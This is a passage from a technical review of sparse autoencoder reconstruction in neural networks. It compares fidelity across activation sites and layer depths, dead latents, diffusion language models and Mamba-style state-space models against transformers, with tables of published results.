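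The read point may also explain why Gemma's attention outputs have no such advantage, since the Gemma suites read attention before $W_O$, where the variance is more evenly spread. The same reconstruction can also have a very different FVU before and after $W_O$. Suppose the head results have a variance of 1 along each of two directions, and an SAE reconstructs the first perfectly but misses the second completely, which gives an FVU of 0.5. If $W_O$ triples the first direction and leaves the second unchanged, their variances become 9 and 1, and the FVU falls to 0.1.

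Gemma 2's architecture also affects its delta loss for attention, because the model rescales each attention output to a standard length after $W_O$, before adding it to the residual stream. An SAE's reconstruction is usually shorter than the original, typically about 84% of its length at an FVU of 0.3. Gemma 2's rescaling corrects this difference in length, whereas Qwen3 and Llama add the attention output without rescaling it. Rescaling may therefore explain some of the gap between attention and the residual stream in Gemma 2.

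For MLP outputs, the difference is in the activations themselves. The Gemma SAEs take them as input after a similar rescaling, which gives every token's vector roughly the same length, so no single token can dominate the variance. In Qwen3, a few tokens with very large MLP outputs could raise or lower explained variance, depending on how well the SAE reconstructs them.

Training text is another possible cause. In Qwen3-8B, the effective rank of the residual stream fell from 77% on Chinese text to 49% on code, while the effective rank of the attention output hardly changed. The residual stream may therefore look easier to reconstruct on narrow text. The Qwen3 suite used only educational web pages, whereas the Gemma suites used broader text that resembles their models' pretraining data. Training SAEs at all three sites of one Qwen3 model on both kinds of text would show how much the choice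 of text matters.

### Dead latents

Low dimensionality also has a cost for SAE training, since it goes along with many dead latents, which never become active. Wang and colleagues count a latent as dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Llama-3.1-8B, with these results:

| Layer and site | Effective rank | Dead, L0 = 32 | Dead, L0 = 64 | Dead, L0 = 128 |
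|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the Llama Scope suite, they found the most dead latents at the attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers. These sites also had the lowest effective rank. He et al. had written that dead latents were rarely an issue in their SAEs, but they plotted activation frequencies for only three layers of the residual stream.

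The proposed cause is a mismatch between the SAE's random starting directions and the activations. If activations vary only in a plane within three-dimensional space, a latent that starts along (0.1, 0.1, 0.99) overlaps only weakly with any of them, so TopK selects latents closer to the plane instead. A latent that is never selected gets no training signal and doesn't change. But in thousands of dimensions, nearly all random directions overlap with the active subspace to a similar extent, so this can't be the full explanation, and Wang and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

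Their figures also show that effective rank isn't the only factor. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same rank, but with 32 active latents, 46% of the dictionary is dead at layer 15 and only 0.3% at layer 23.

Changing the starting directions helps. Wang and colleagues projected them onto the 768 directions with the most variance and then trained as usual. At layer 15, with 50 active latents, the number of dead latents fell from about 16,100 to 4. Projecting onto a random subspace instead made results worse. In a dictionary of a million latents, combining the method with an optimiser that updates only the active latents reduced the dead share from 87% to below 1%. The projection made little difference when training started with a high L0 and then lowered it, as He and colleagues did.

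Reconstruction improved much less. At layer 15, the normalised squared error fell from 0.334 to 0.317, and the rise in loss shrank from 0.0084 to 0.0078. At layer 7, where 79% of the latents had been dead, the error fell from 0.329 to 0.289. Dead latents therefore waste a large part of the dictionary but account for only a small part of the error at attention outputs.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a different cause. With the same design and settings, its SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. If all activations share a large average component, latents that point against it start with a negative overlap on every input, and the ReLU keeps them at zero. The SAE can learn a bias that cancels the shared component, but a larger component takes longer to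 cancel. In the hardest cases, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million training steps.

Wang and colleagues' experiment can't separate this explanation from theirs. They subtract the mean before measuring effective rank, so the measure doesn't detect a shared component. Projecting the starting directions onto the high-variance subspace also removes their overlap with any part of the mean outside that subspace, so the improved starting point could work for either reason or both. Training on mean-subtracted activations from random starting directions would help tell the two explanations apart.

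### Rankings in each study

The studies use different measures and read points, so the table is more reliable for comparing sites within a row than for comparing rows.

| Study | Model | Measure | Ranking of the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | FVU | Roughly equal |
| | | Delta loss | Residual stream worst |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 | FVU | Roughly equal |
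| | | Delta loss | Residual stream worst |
| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* | Qwen3-1.7B | Explained variance | High at all three |
| | | "Delta LM loss", probably a share recovered | Attention output worst |
| | Qwen3-4B | Explained variance | Middle-layer MLP output worst |
| | | "Delta LM loss", probably a share recovered | Attention output worst |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Explained share of squared length | Residual stream generally best |
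| | | Delta loss | Residual stream generally best |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Dead latents | Attention output worse than residual stream |
| Kissane and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Loss recovered | Attention output only, 76% to 99% |

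## How does sparse reconstruction change from early to late layers?

Early layers of the residual stream are usually the easiest to reconstruct. The middle layers are the hardest in some models, and the last layers are in others. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the middle is the easiest of the three depths tested. Outliers can also make one of these patterns look like another, because they tend to inflate explained variance most in the middle layers.

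### GPT-2 Small

An early set of SAEs, released in 2024, was trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small at the input to each of its 12 blocks. Each SAE had about 25,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens with the same L1 penalty. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* reports that reconstruction got worse in later layers and improved again just before the end. The table shows six of the 12 layers. GPT-2 Small's own loss was about 3.3.

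| Input to block | Explained variance | L0 | Loss on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 26 | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.9% | 50 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.1% | 71 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.1% | 54 | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 3.57 |

The near-perfect score at block 0 isn't surprising, since the stream there contains only the embeddings of a token and its position.

The number of active latents (L0) rose from 12 at block 0 to 71 at block 9, partly because activations grow with depth and the same sparsity penalty allows more active latents where activations are larger. Reconstruction was worse in later layers even with more active latents, so the decline would probably have been steeper at equal L0.

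Reconstruction improves at the end only in explained variance, which rose by two percentage points between blocks 10 and 11. The loss also rose, from 3.52 to 3.57.

The profile also depends on the length of the text. These SAEs were trained on 128-token passages, and another researcher reproduced the original results at that length. When the same researcher ran two of the SAEs on longer passages, block 1 had higher explained variance than block 7 (92% versus 82%) but also a much higher loss (5.95 versus 4.29). One possible reason is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, and the SAEs were not trained on the later ones.

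### Newer models at three depths

In the appendix to Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues plot fidelity against L0 for layers spread roughly evenly through Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They describe performance as consistent and smoothly varying, but don't give the values in a table. Delisle and Tan scored released SAEs from several suites on the same Wikipedia text, and they report numbers for an early, a middle and a late layer.

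Their Qwen3-8B figures are for SAEs from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen team trained SAEs on every layer of seven models, with either 50 or 100 active latents. The team left activations with extreme norms out of the training data, so the table uses the scores Delisle and Tan computed without those activations. Each cell gives total FVU, then content FVU, which ignores the direction with the most variance.

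| Model | Layers | Latents | L0 | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6, 12, 22 | 16K | 38–42 | 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9, 21, 35 | 131K | 49–58 | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.22 / 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7, 13, 22 | 16K | 58–62 | 0.06 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.27 | 0.20 / 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6, 16, 27 | 32K | 29–32 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
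| Qwen3-8B | 7, 18, 30 | 65K | 50 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.28 / 0.31 |

In four of the five models, content FVU rises from the early layer to the middle one. It then falls in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B and stays level in the two smaller Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B, FVU is lowest in the middle layer, and the layers rank in the same order with a dictionary four times as large.

The middle layer can look easiest to reconstruct by total FVU when it is hardest by content FVU. In Gemma 2 9B, with 16K latents and an L0 of 114 to 127, total FVU was 0.23, 0.18 and 0.25 at layers 9, 21 and 35, while content FVU was 0.24, 0.28 and 0.26. The ratio of the two scores implies that a single direction holds about 36% of the variance at layer 21, compared with 4% at layer 9 and 5% at layer 35.

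The gap between content FVU and total FVU also qualifies the earlier comparison of activation sites in the Gemma 2 models, which used layers 12 and 20. Content FVU is 25% higher than total FVU at layer 12 of the 2B model and 56% higher at layer 21 of the 9B model, well above the typical gap in Gemma Scope. Total FVU may therefore understate how hard the residual stream's ordinary content is to reconstruct in those middle layers.

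The distortion is much larger in Qwen3-8B. With the outliers removed, reconstruction is worst at the middle layer, as the table shows. With every token included, it instead appears to improve greatly with depth, as total FVU falls from 1.02 at layer 7 to 0.23 at layer 18 and 0.07 at layer 30.

The cutoff for removing outliers also matters. A cutoff of 20 times the median length removed the outliers at layers 7 and 18 but none at layer 30, where they are shorter relative to the other activations. Using that cutoff at all three layers would give 0.24, 0.33 and 0.07, which could make the late layer look by far the easiest to reconstruct. A cutoff of five or ten times the median worked at all three layers.

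Delisle and Tan also measured the dominant direction's share of the variance across the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. The share rose from 5% in the embeddings to 93% by layer 3 and was still 87% at layer 8, then fell to 45% at layer 10 and 6% after the final normalisation. Total FVU is therefore most misleading in the middle of such a model. In untrained copies, the share stayed between about 4% and 5% throughout.

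### The same L0 in every layer

The *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* includes an SAE for each of the 30 layers of a small language model, all with 18,432 latents and an L0 of 50. Keeping these settings the same across layers removes the problem with the GPT-2 Small results. Explained variance was highest at layer 11, at 0.989, and lowest at the last layer, at 0.873. The middle layers therefore seem easiest to reconstruct, but outliers could produce the same pattern. Measuring content FVU would show which explanation is right.

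Transformers trained on other kinds of data have different profiles. Geneformer's tokens are the genes active in a cell. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports results for all 18 Geneformer layers, with 32 active latents. Explained variance peaked at about 85% in layers 3 and 4, then fell to 77% by the last layer, with a brief recovery around layers 10 and 11.

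*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders with 16 active latents to each of ten layers in a transformer for medical records. Explained variance was almost perfect at the first layer, lowest at layer 6 and partly recovered by the final layer. The low point was at the same layer on two separate clinical datasets, so it probably doesn't depend on one particular set of patients.

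### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained residual-stream SAEs on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and, for comparison, on two ordinary models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. The SAEs had 16K latents and covered six layers of each model, from layer 1 to layer 27 or 30, at six values of L0. For the diffusion models, they trained separate SAEs for masked and visible positions.

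In LLaDA, explained variance rose with L0 in every layer tested. Shallow and middle layers reached high values at a moderate L0, while deeper layers typically needed a larger L0 to match them. Very sparse SAEs also changed the loss more in deep layers. The general pattern was the same in Dream.

The advantage of early layers may come partly from the measure. DLM-Scope uses the same version of explained variance as Llama Scope, and a large shared component raises this score. Every masked position starts from the same mask embedding, which probably remains a large shared component in the first few layers.

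The diffusion models differed most from ordinary ones on delta loss. Inserting an SAE usually raised the loss in ordinary models, but a very sparse SAE could lower it in shallow layers of Dream and LLaDA. The change in those layers generally shrank towards zero as L0 increased.

A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss means that the SAE's errors alter the model's predictions in a way that happens to help. A reconstruction with a delta loss of −0.1 is therefore no more faithful than one with a delta loss of +0.1, and KL divergence would be a better measure for comparing layers in these models.

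Lieberum and colleagues saw a similar effect in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where SAEs trained on the base model sometimes lowered the loss on users' prompts. They suggest this is because chat training teaches a model to write responses rather than predict what users will say.

The deepest layer, layer 27, was also the least stable under further training. At the five shallower layers, SAEs trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained directly on that version. At layer 27, the base-trained SAEs raised the loss much more.

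### Content carried forward from earlier layers

A late activation in the residual stream contains much of what earlier layers wrote, and an SAE's explained variance includes its reconstruction of that older content. Suppose an earlier layer predicts 80% of a later layer's variance, and the later layer's SAE explains 90% of the total. If the SAE reconstructs the predictable part perfectly, it explains only half of the remaining 20%, which is the new content.

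Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, separate the two parts. They select a few layers and fit an affine map, which is a matrix $A$ plus a constant $c$, from each selected layer to the next:

$$h_{m+1} \approx A_m h_m + c_m$$

They then train the later layer's SAE only on the remainder:

$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m)$$

To rebuild the full activation, they apply the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the SAE's output:

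$$\hat{h}_{m+1} = A_m \hat{h}_m + c_m + \hat{r}_{m+1}$$

The experiments used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B and layers from 2 to 26 of Gemma 2 9B, spaced four, six or eight apart. Every SAE had 65,536 latents, and ordinary SAEs with the same L0 were trained for comparison. The affine maps explained a large share of the later layers' variance in both models, but in Gemma the share fell as the selected layers got farther apart.

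The remainder was harder to reconstruct than the full activation. In Pythia, with L0 between 40 and 320, ordinary SAEs explained 82% to 90% of the variance in the full activation, while the new SAEs explained 70% to 83% of the variance in the remainder. After the maps added the predictable part back, the figures were 78% to 86%, still below those of the ordinary SAEs. So part of a later layer's score comes from content carried over from earlier layers, which is easier to reconstruct.

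Predictable information differs slightly from information carried forward. An affine map can rotate and stretch activations, so it also predicts new computation that is nearly linear. But the map uses only one position at a time. If attention brings in the word "board" from an earlier position, most of that information will count as new, even though the stream already held it there.

Poduval and colleagues then replaced all the selected layers at once. In one test on Pythia, each SAE encoded activations from an unmodified run of the model. ReSAE had the lower loss at every L0, and at an L0 of 320 its loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the clean model. In a more realistic test, the later SAEs encoded activations that the earlier replacements had already changed. Ordinary SAEs did better at very low L0, but ReSAE did better at 160 and 320. In Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of 160, replacing the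 layers in this more realistic way raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAE and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs.

They take this as evidence that ReSAE uses its latents for the parts of the activation that matter to later computation. But the comparison gives ReSAE an advantage. Once the last selected layer's reconstruction has replaced the whole stream, the model's loss depends on that reconstruction alone. An ordinary SAE builds it from the active latents of one layer, whereas ReSAE also uses those of the earlier selected layers, through the chain of maps. With four selected layers and an L0 of 40, ReSAE can use up to 160 active latents, while the ordinary SAE uses 40. The extra latents don't explain why ReSAE has a lower explained variance, so they are probably not the whole reason for its lower loss. A fairer test would give the last ordinary SAE as many active latents as ReSAE uses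 in total.

Delta losses from separate layers don't simply add up. With ordinary SAEs in Pythia, replacing four layers together gave a much smaller delta loss than the sum from replacing each one separately, especially at low L0. This makes sense if the SAEs lose some of the same details, because a later SAE can't lose a detail that an earlier one has already removed. With ReSAE, the combined delta loss was much closer to the sum when L0 was 80 or more.

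ReSAE's latents were also better for sparse probing in Pythia. At an L0 of 40, the best five latents gave an accuracy of 0.879, compared with 0.849 for ordinary SAEs. But ReSAE's latents were usually worse for removing a misleading correlation from a classifier without harming its main task.

### Latents across layers

If late layers mostly carry older content, the same latents might stay active from layer to layer. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) tested this by training one SAE on residual stream activations from all layers. The SAE processes each layer's activation separately but uses the same dictionary throughout. With 32 active latents, average FVU was between 0.08 and 0.11 in five Pythia models, which Lawson and colleagues found comparable to the FVU of single-layer SAEs.

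For a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer, rather than switching on at some layer and remaining active afterwards as expected. The layer at which it was active varied from token to token.

They measured this with the variance of the layer number, weighted by how active the latent is at each layer. For example, suppose a latent is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another, with equal strength. The variance is zero for each token alone but 9 for the two together. In the models they tested, the variance for a single token was about 1% to 10% of the same latent's variance over all tokens. The variance over all tokens was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents combined, so most latents were not tied to one part of the network.

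A network could store the same content along different directions in different layers, and a latent with a fixed direction would fail to capture it across those layers. To test for this, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens, a set of learned affine maps that translate each layer's activations into the coordinates of the last layer. With the tuned lens, latents stayed active over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall results hardly changed.

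The limit of 32 active latents may be another reason why few latents remain active across layers. Lawson and colleagues rescale activations before encoding them, so a feature that keeps the same strength while the residual stream grows becomes relatively weaker. For example, a component of length 3 is 30% as long as an activation of length 10, but only 10% as long as one of length 30. Its latent may then drop out of the top 32 even though the stream still contains the information. This would also explain how an affine map can predict much of a later layer while few latents remain active. One could test this by training the same SAE with a much larger L0 and checking whether latents stay active across more layers.

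In larger models, activations in neighbouring layers were more similar and latents were active across more layers. Results from the smallest Pythia models may therefore exaggerate how much the sparse code changes with depth.

### Is the middle the hardest part?

Middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct in only some of these models. Content FVU was highest at the middle layer in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, and reconstruction of the medical-records transformer was also worst at a layer past its midpoint. In Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, the middle and late layers were about equally hard. The late layer was hardest in Llama-3.1-8B, and explained variance was lowest at or near the end in GPT-2 Small, SmolLM2 and Geneformer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports weak middle-layer scores for Qwen3-4B, but these are for MLP outputs, not the residual stream.

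The advantage of early layers is more consistent and can be large. In Gemma 2 2B, the layer 6 SAE had a content FVU of 0.24 with 38 active latents, while SAEs with the same dictionary size had an FVU of 0.26 with 82 latents at layer 12 and 72 at layer 22. A low L0 therefore hurts reconstruction more in that model's later layers, as it did in the diffusion models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the clearest exception, the early layer was harder to reconstruct than the middle one at nearly the same L0.

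The layers rank differently again on delta loss. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 64 active latents at three layers of Pythia-1.4B. The model's loss on the reconstructions was 3.25 at layer 3, 3.23 at layer 12 and 3.67 at the final layer. Reconstructing the last layer also did the most damage in GPT-2 Small on short passages, but *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* found that reconstructions in later layers preserved the output better. In Qwen3-1.7B, the drop on the loss measure comes much earlier, in layers 2 to 4.

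## Are state-space models as decomposable as transformers?

State-space models are probably as decomposable as transformers in the residual stream. SAEs find many of the same latents in Mamba, the best-known state-space language model, as in a transformer of similar size. However, no published study seems to compare SAE reconstruction errors on the two architectures under matched conditions. The recurrent state is harder to judge, because sparse dictionaries for it have worked in some models and failed in others.

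### One token through a Mamba block

Like a transformer block, a Mamba block reads the residual stream and adds its result back, but it has no attention and no separate MLP. It first applies two linear maps to the stream $r_i$ at the current position. One produces a vector $x_i$, which the block later uses to update its memory. The other, followed by SiLU (a smooth function similar to ReLU), produces a gate $g_i$, which the block uses at the end.

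A local convolution then replaces each coordinate of $x_i$ with a weighted sum of that coordinate's values at the current and three preceding positions. Another SiLU gives the output, $c_i$, which can combine neighbouring tokens such as "black" and "board" but nothing more than three positions back.

Longer memory comes from the recurrent state $h$. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) describes its update as a decay followed by a write, which in the symbols used here is

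$$h_i = e^{\Delta_i A}\,h_{i-1} + \Delta_i B_i\,c_i$$

The block computes $\Delta_i$ and $B_i$ from each input, so the current token controls how much of the old state the block keeps. For a number in the state with $A = -1$, the update keeps 90% of the old value and adds $0.1 B_i c_i$ when $\Delta_i$ is 0.1. When $\Delta_i$ is 3, it keeps 5% and adds $3 B_i c_i$, so the current token's contribution nearly replaces the old value.

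Finally, the block reads the state with a vector $C_i$, which also depends on the input, and adds a direct contribution from $c_i$. It multiplies the result $s_i$ by the gate, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the product to the stream:

$$r_i^{\text{new}} = r_i + W_o\,(s_i \circ g_i)$$

One block therefore does both jobs that a transformer divides between attention and the MLP. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) points out that some interpretability methods transfer poorly because there are no attention patterns to edit. The residual stream after each block is the only activation site with a direct counterpart in a transformer.

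Each block's recurrent state holds what that block has kept from all tokens so far, while the residual stream at one position holds what the blocks have computed for the current token. In Mamba-130M, each block's state has 24,576 numbers (16 for each of 1,536 channels), and the stream has 768. The input to an SAE on the stream includes information from a block's state only if the block reads it out at that position.

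The convolution also affects where information enters the state. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied how Mamba-130M predicts "board" after a second "black" when "blackboard" appeared earlier in the text. They used random tokens in place of the real words. In a second run, they changed the token in the place of "board", took one layer's state from just before the second "black", and inserted it into the original run. Inserting layer 17's state lowered the score for the correct next token by 8 to 10 points. No other layer's state lowered it by more than 2.2.

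They then changed layer 17's input to the state at one position at a time. Changing it at "board" had almost no effect, but changing it one token later lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. At that later position, the convolution had combined "black" and "board" into one write. A researcher who examined only the write at "board" would have missed the association. Wang and colleagues don't know why Mamba delays the write, but they saw the same delay in a second task.

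### Latents shared with a transformer

To compare the two architectures, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams after every block of Mamba-130M and of Pythia-160M, a transformer. Both models have a 768-dimensional stream, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text. Mamba has 24 blocks to Pythia's 12. Every SAE had 24,576 latents and an L1 penalty.

For each Pythia latent, they recorded its activation on a million tokens of web text and searched all the Mamba latents for the one whose activation correlated with it most strongly. They then repeated the search with two other sets of latents in place of Mamba's to see how much disagreement arises even when the architecture stays the same.

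| Source of the other latents | What differs | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | SAE seed | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a retrained Pythia | Model seed and SAE | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba-130M | Architecture, model and SAE | 0.74 |

Switching from Pythia to Mamba lowered the mean by only 0.02 more than retraining Pythia did. For more than 60% of Pythia latents, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the retrained Pythia. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, because its 24 SAEs provide twice as many candidate matches as Pythia's 12. With equal numbers of SAEs, the gap might be a little wider.

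More than 30% of Pythia latents had a correlation above 0.95 with at least one Mamba latent. But latents with a correlation near 1 typically respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, and SAEs find such latents in untrained transformers too. Running the same comparison on an untrained Mamba and an untrained Pythia would show how much of the agreement comes from the text alone.

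Latents for more complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The features may still be the same, because the correlation also depends on how strongly each latent responds. For example, if two latents are active on the same two tokens out of 100, one with strengths 1 and 3 and the other with 3 and 1, their correlation is only 0.59. Correlations between the two Pythia models fell with complexity in much the same way, so the architecture is probably not the main cause of the drop. Most latents with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

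Wang and colleagues tried to match individual neurons in Pythia's MLPs with the activations that follow SiLU in Mamba and found almost no similarity. They cite earlier work in which 1% to 5% of neurons recurred across transformers trained from different seeds. The contrast with the SAE result is striking, but the comparison is not quite fair because the two sets of neurons come from different kinds of component, while both sets of SAEs take their input from the residual stream.

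The matching latents also appear in a similar order in both models. A latent at layer 4 of Pythia usually has its best match near layer 8 of Mamba, which is at the same relative depth. Early layers deviate somewhat from this pattern when the search starts from Mamba's latents. Mamba's first seven layers tend to match Pythia's first three, whereas proportional depth would predict about three and a half. Mamba's first five match Pythia's first two, especially the first. Wang and colleagues conclude that simple features dominate a larger share of Mamba's layers. This also explains why the average correlation is higher when the search starts from Mamba.

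Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on RWKV-4, a recurrent language model with 169 million parameters. RWKV also carries context forward in a state, but its layers alternate between mixing information across time and mixing it across channels. According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), the state is a vector in version 4 and a matrix in version 5. RWKV's correlations with Pythia were slightly lower than Mamba's. Wang and colleagues tested only one small model of each kind, and they sensibly decline to conclude that Mamba resembles a transformer more closely than RWKV does.

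### The claim that 99.98% of features align

A September 2026 paper makes a much stronger claim. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in Pythia. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. Their measure was the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both latents are active divided by the number where at least one is:

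$$J = \frac{|M \cap P|}{|M \cup P|}$$

Each of 12,288 Mamba latents was paired with the Pythia latent that gave the highest $J$. These scores ranged only from 0.23 to 0.41. A pair counted as aligned if its $J$ was above 0.35, and 12,285 pairs met this threshold.

That cut-off is low. If two latents are active equally often and have a $J$ of 0.35, they coincide on only 52% of the tokens where each is active. Even the best pair in the study would coincide on only 58%. Nagaraj and colleagues also chose the cut-off after seeing the range of scores, and no feature would have aligned at a cut-off of 0.5, so the 99.98% mostly reflects their choice of cut-off.

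The study has no chance baseline either. If two unrelated latents are each active on a share $p$ of tokens, their expected similarity is about $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.005 for latents active on 1% of tokens, so a score of 0.35 would be well above chance, but for latents active on 52% of tokens, 0.35 is the score expected by chance. The paper counts any activation above zero and doesn't report L0, so we can't tell which case applies.

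The narrow range suggests that many of the latents weren't sparse. Wang and colleagues found many near-perfect correlations in the same Mamba model, so if both dictionaries contained clean latents for single words, some pairs should have had a $J$ close to 1. None of the 12,288 did. A poorly trained Mamba SAE could also have caused this.

The SAEs also differed in size. Pythia-70M's had 32,768 latents, almost three times as many as Mamba's, even though Pythia's stream has 512 dimensions and Mamba's has 768. The larger dictionary gives each Mamba latent more possible matches. The size difference also weakens the paper's other main finding, that one Mamba latent responds to web addresses, school grades and foreign words while its Pythia match responds only to times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine these features, but its smaller SAE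 dictionary could also be the cause.

The paper acknowledges the unequal dictionaries, the missing baseline and the improvised cut-offs. Its result is consistent with the architectures being broadly similar, but Wang and colleagues' comparison with retrained transformers is much better evidence for that.

### The missing reconstruction test

Similar latents don't guarantee equal reconstruction. Two SAEs could share most of their latents while one leaves twice as much variance unexplained, particularly if the shared latents are the easy ones. A fair test would compare FVU at the same relative depth and L0, with proportionally sized dictionaries and the same treatment of outliers.

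The public SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* come closest to allowing a controlled comparison between architectures. Qwen3-1.7B, a transformer, and Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid with both attention and recurrent layers, have residual streams of the same width. So do Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Within each pair, the SAEs have the same number of latents and the same two values of L0, and the Qwen team trained them all with one procedure. But the team does not report FVU for either family in its account of the training.

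Anyone could score these SAEs on the same text. The outliers would have to be removed first, because they were found most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, the transformers in these pairs. Even then, a difference in FVU might come from the models' pretraining rather than their architecture. A hybrid's residual stream also contains the output of attention layers, so the result wouldn't show whether a pure state-space model is as decomposable as a transformer.

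The same FVU might also do more damage in one architecture than in the other. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) measured how strongly small changes to the activations affect Mamba and GPT-2. Average gradient sensitivity was 76 in Mamba and 18 in GPT-2. The difference was larger on a worst-case measure, but that measure's standard deviation in Mamba was twice its mean. If Mamba's greater sensitivity extends to SAE errors, a state-space model would need a lower FVU than a transformer to reach the same delta loss.

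The same paper reports that Mamba's activations are sparser than GPT-2's in early layers (60% versus 55%), and that sparsity falls to 15% with depth in both models. These figures measure how unevenly variance is spread across subspaces, not whether a few latents can reconstruct an activation, so they are weak evidence about SAEs.

### Recovering text from the recurrent state

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tested how much of a text survives in Mamba's fixed-size state. They ran a passage through a frozen Mamba model and kept only its final memory (the recurrent state and the last few inputs to the convolution). They then trained a second Mamba model to reconstruct the passage from that memory.

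With Mamba-130M, the F1 overlap between the original and recovered text was 98.6 for passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. Recovery was generally better with larger models, especially on long passages, although the 790M model beat the 1.4B model at two lengths.

Numbers suffered most. In news text, the recovered passages omitted 51% of them with Mamba-130M and 23% with the 1.4B model. Tokens near the start were up to six times as likely to be missing as those near the end. (One figure caption in the paper describes the opposite pattern, but the main text and earlier work both support a bias towards recent tokens.)

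Mamba's state is large enough to store inputs of these lengths. Specifying 256 tokens from its vocabulary of about 50,000 takes at most 4,000 bits, and one layer's state alone has 24,576 numbers. Mamba may never write the details that the second model misses, may let them decay, or may keep them in a form that the second model didn't learn to read. The scores can't distinguish these cases and, as with other trained decoders, may include some lucky guesses.

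The scores aren't comparable with the near-perfect inversion of transformers described earlier, because those methods had the activations at every position, while Hossain and colleagues used only the memory left at the end.

### Writes, queries and rank-1 atoms

Recovering the text from a model's state doesn't show how that state is organised. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) tried to break the state into sparse parts. It focuses on Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, where each attention-like head stores its state as a matrix.

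Every token adds to that matrix by multiplying a key vector $k$ by a value vector $v$. The key determines where the information goes, and the value is the information itself. With $k = (1, 0)$ and $v = (2, 3)$, the write is

$$k v^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A matrix made this way is called an outer product, and it has rank 1, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. A later token reads the state $S$ by computing $S^\top q$ with a query $q$. The query $(1, 0)$ matches the key and gives $(2, 3)$, while $(0, 1)$ gives $(0, 0)$.

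Now let a second token write $(4, -1)$ under the key $(0, 1)$. The state becomes

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 4 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which no longer has rank 1. The query $(1, 0)$ still returns $(2, 3)$, but $(0.6, 0.8)$ returns $(4.4, 1)$, a blend of both values. When a model stores more items than it has perpendicular keys, some blending is unavoidable, much as features interfere in superposition.

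Gated DeltaNet also removes old content before each write:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t v_t^\top$$

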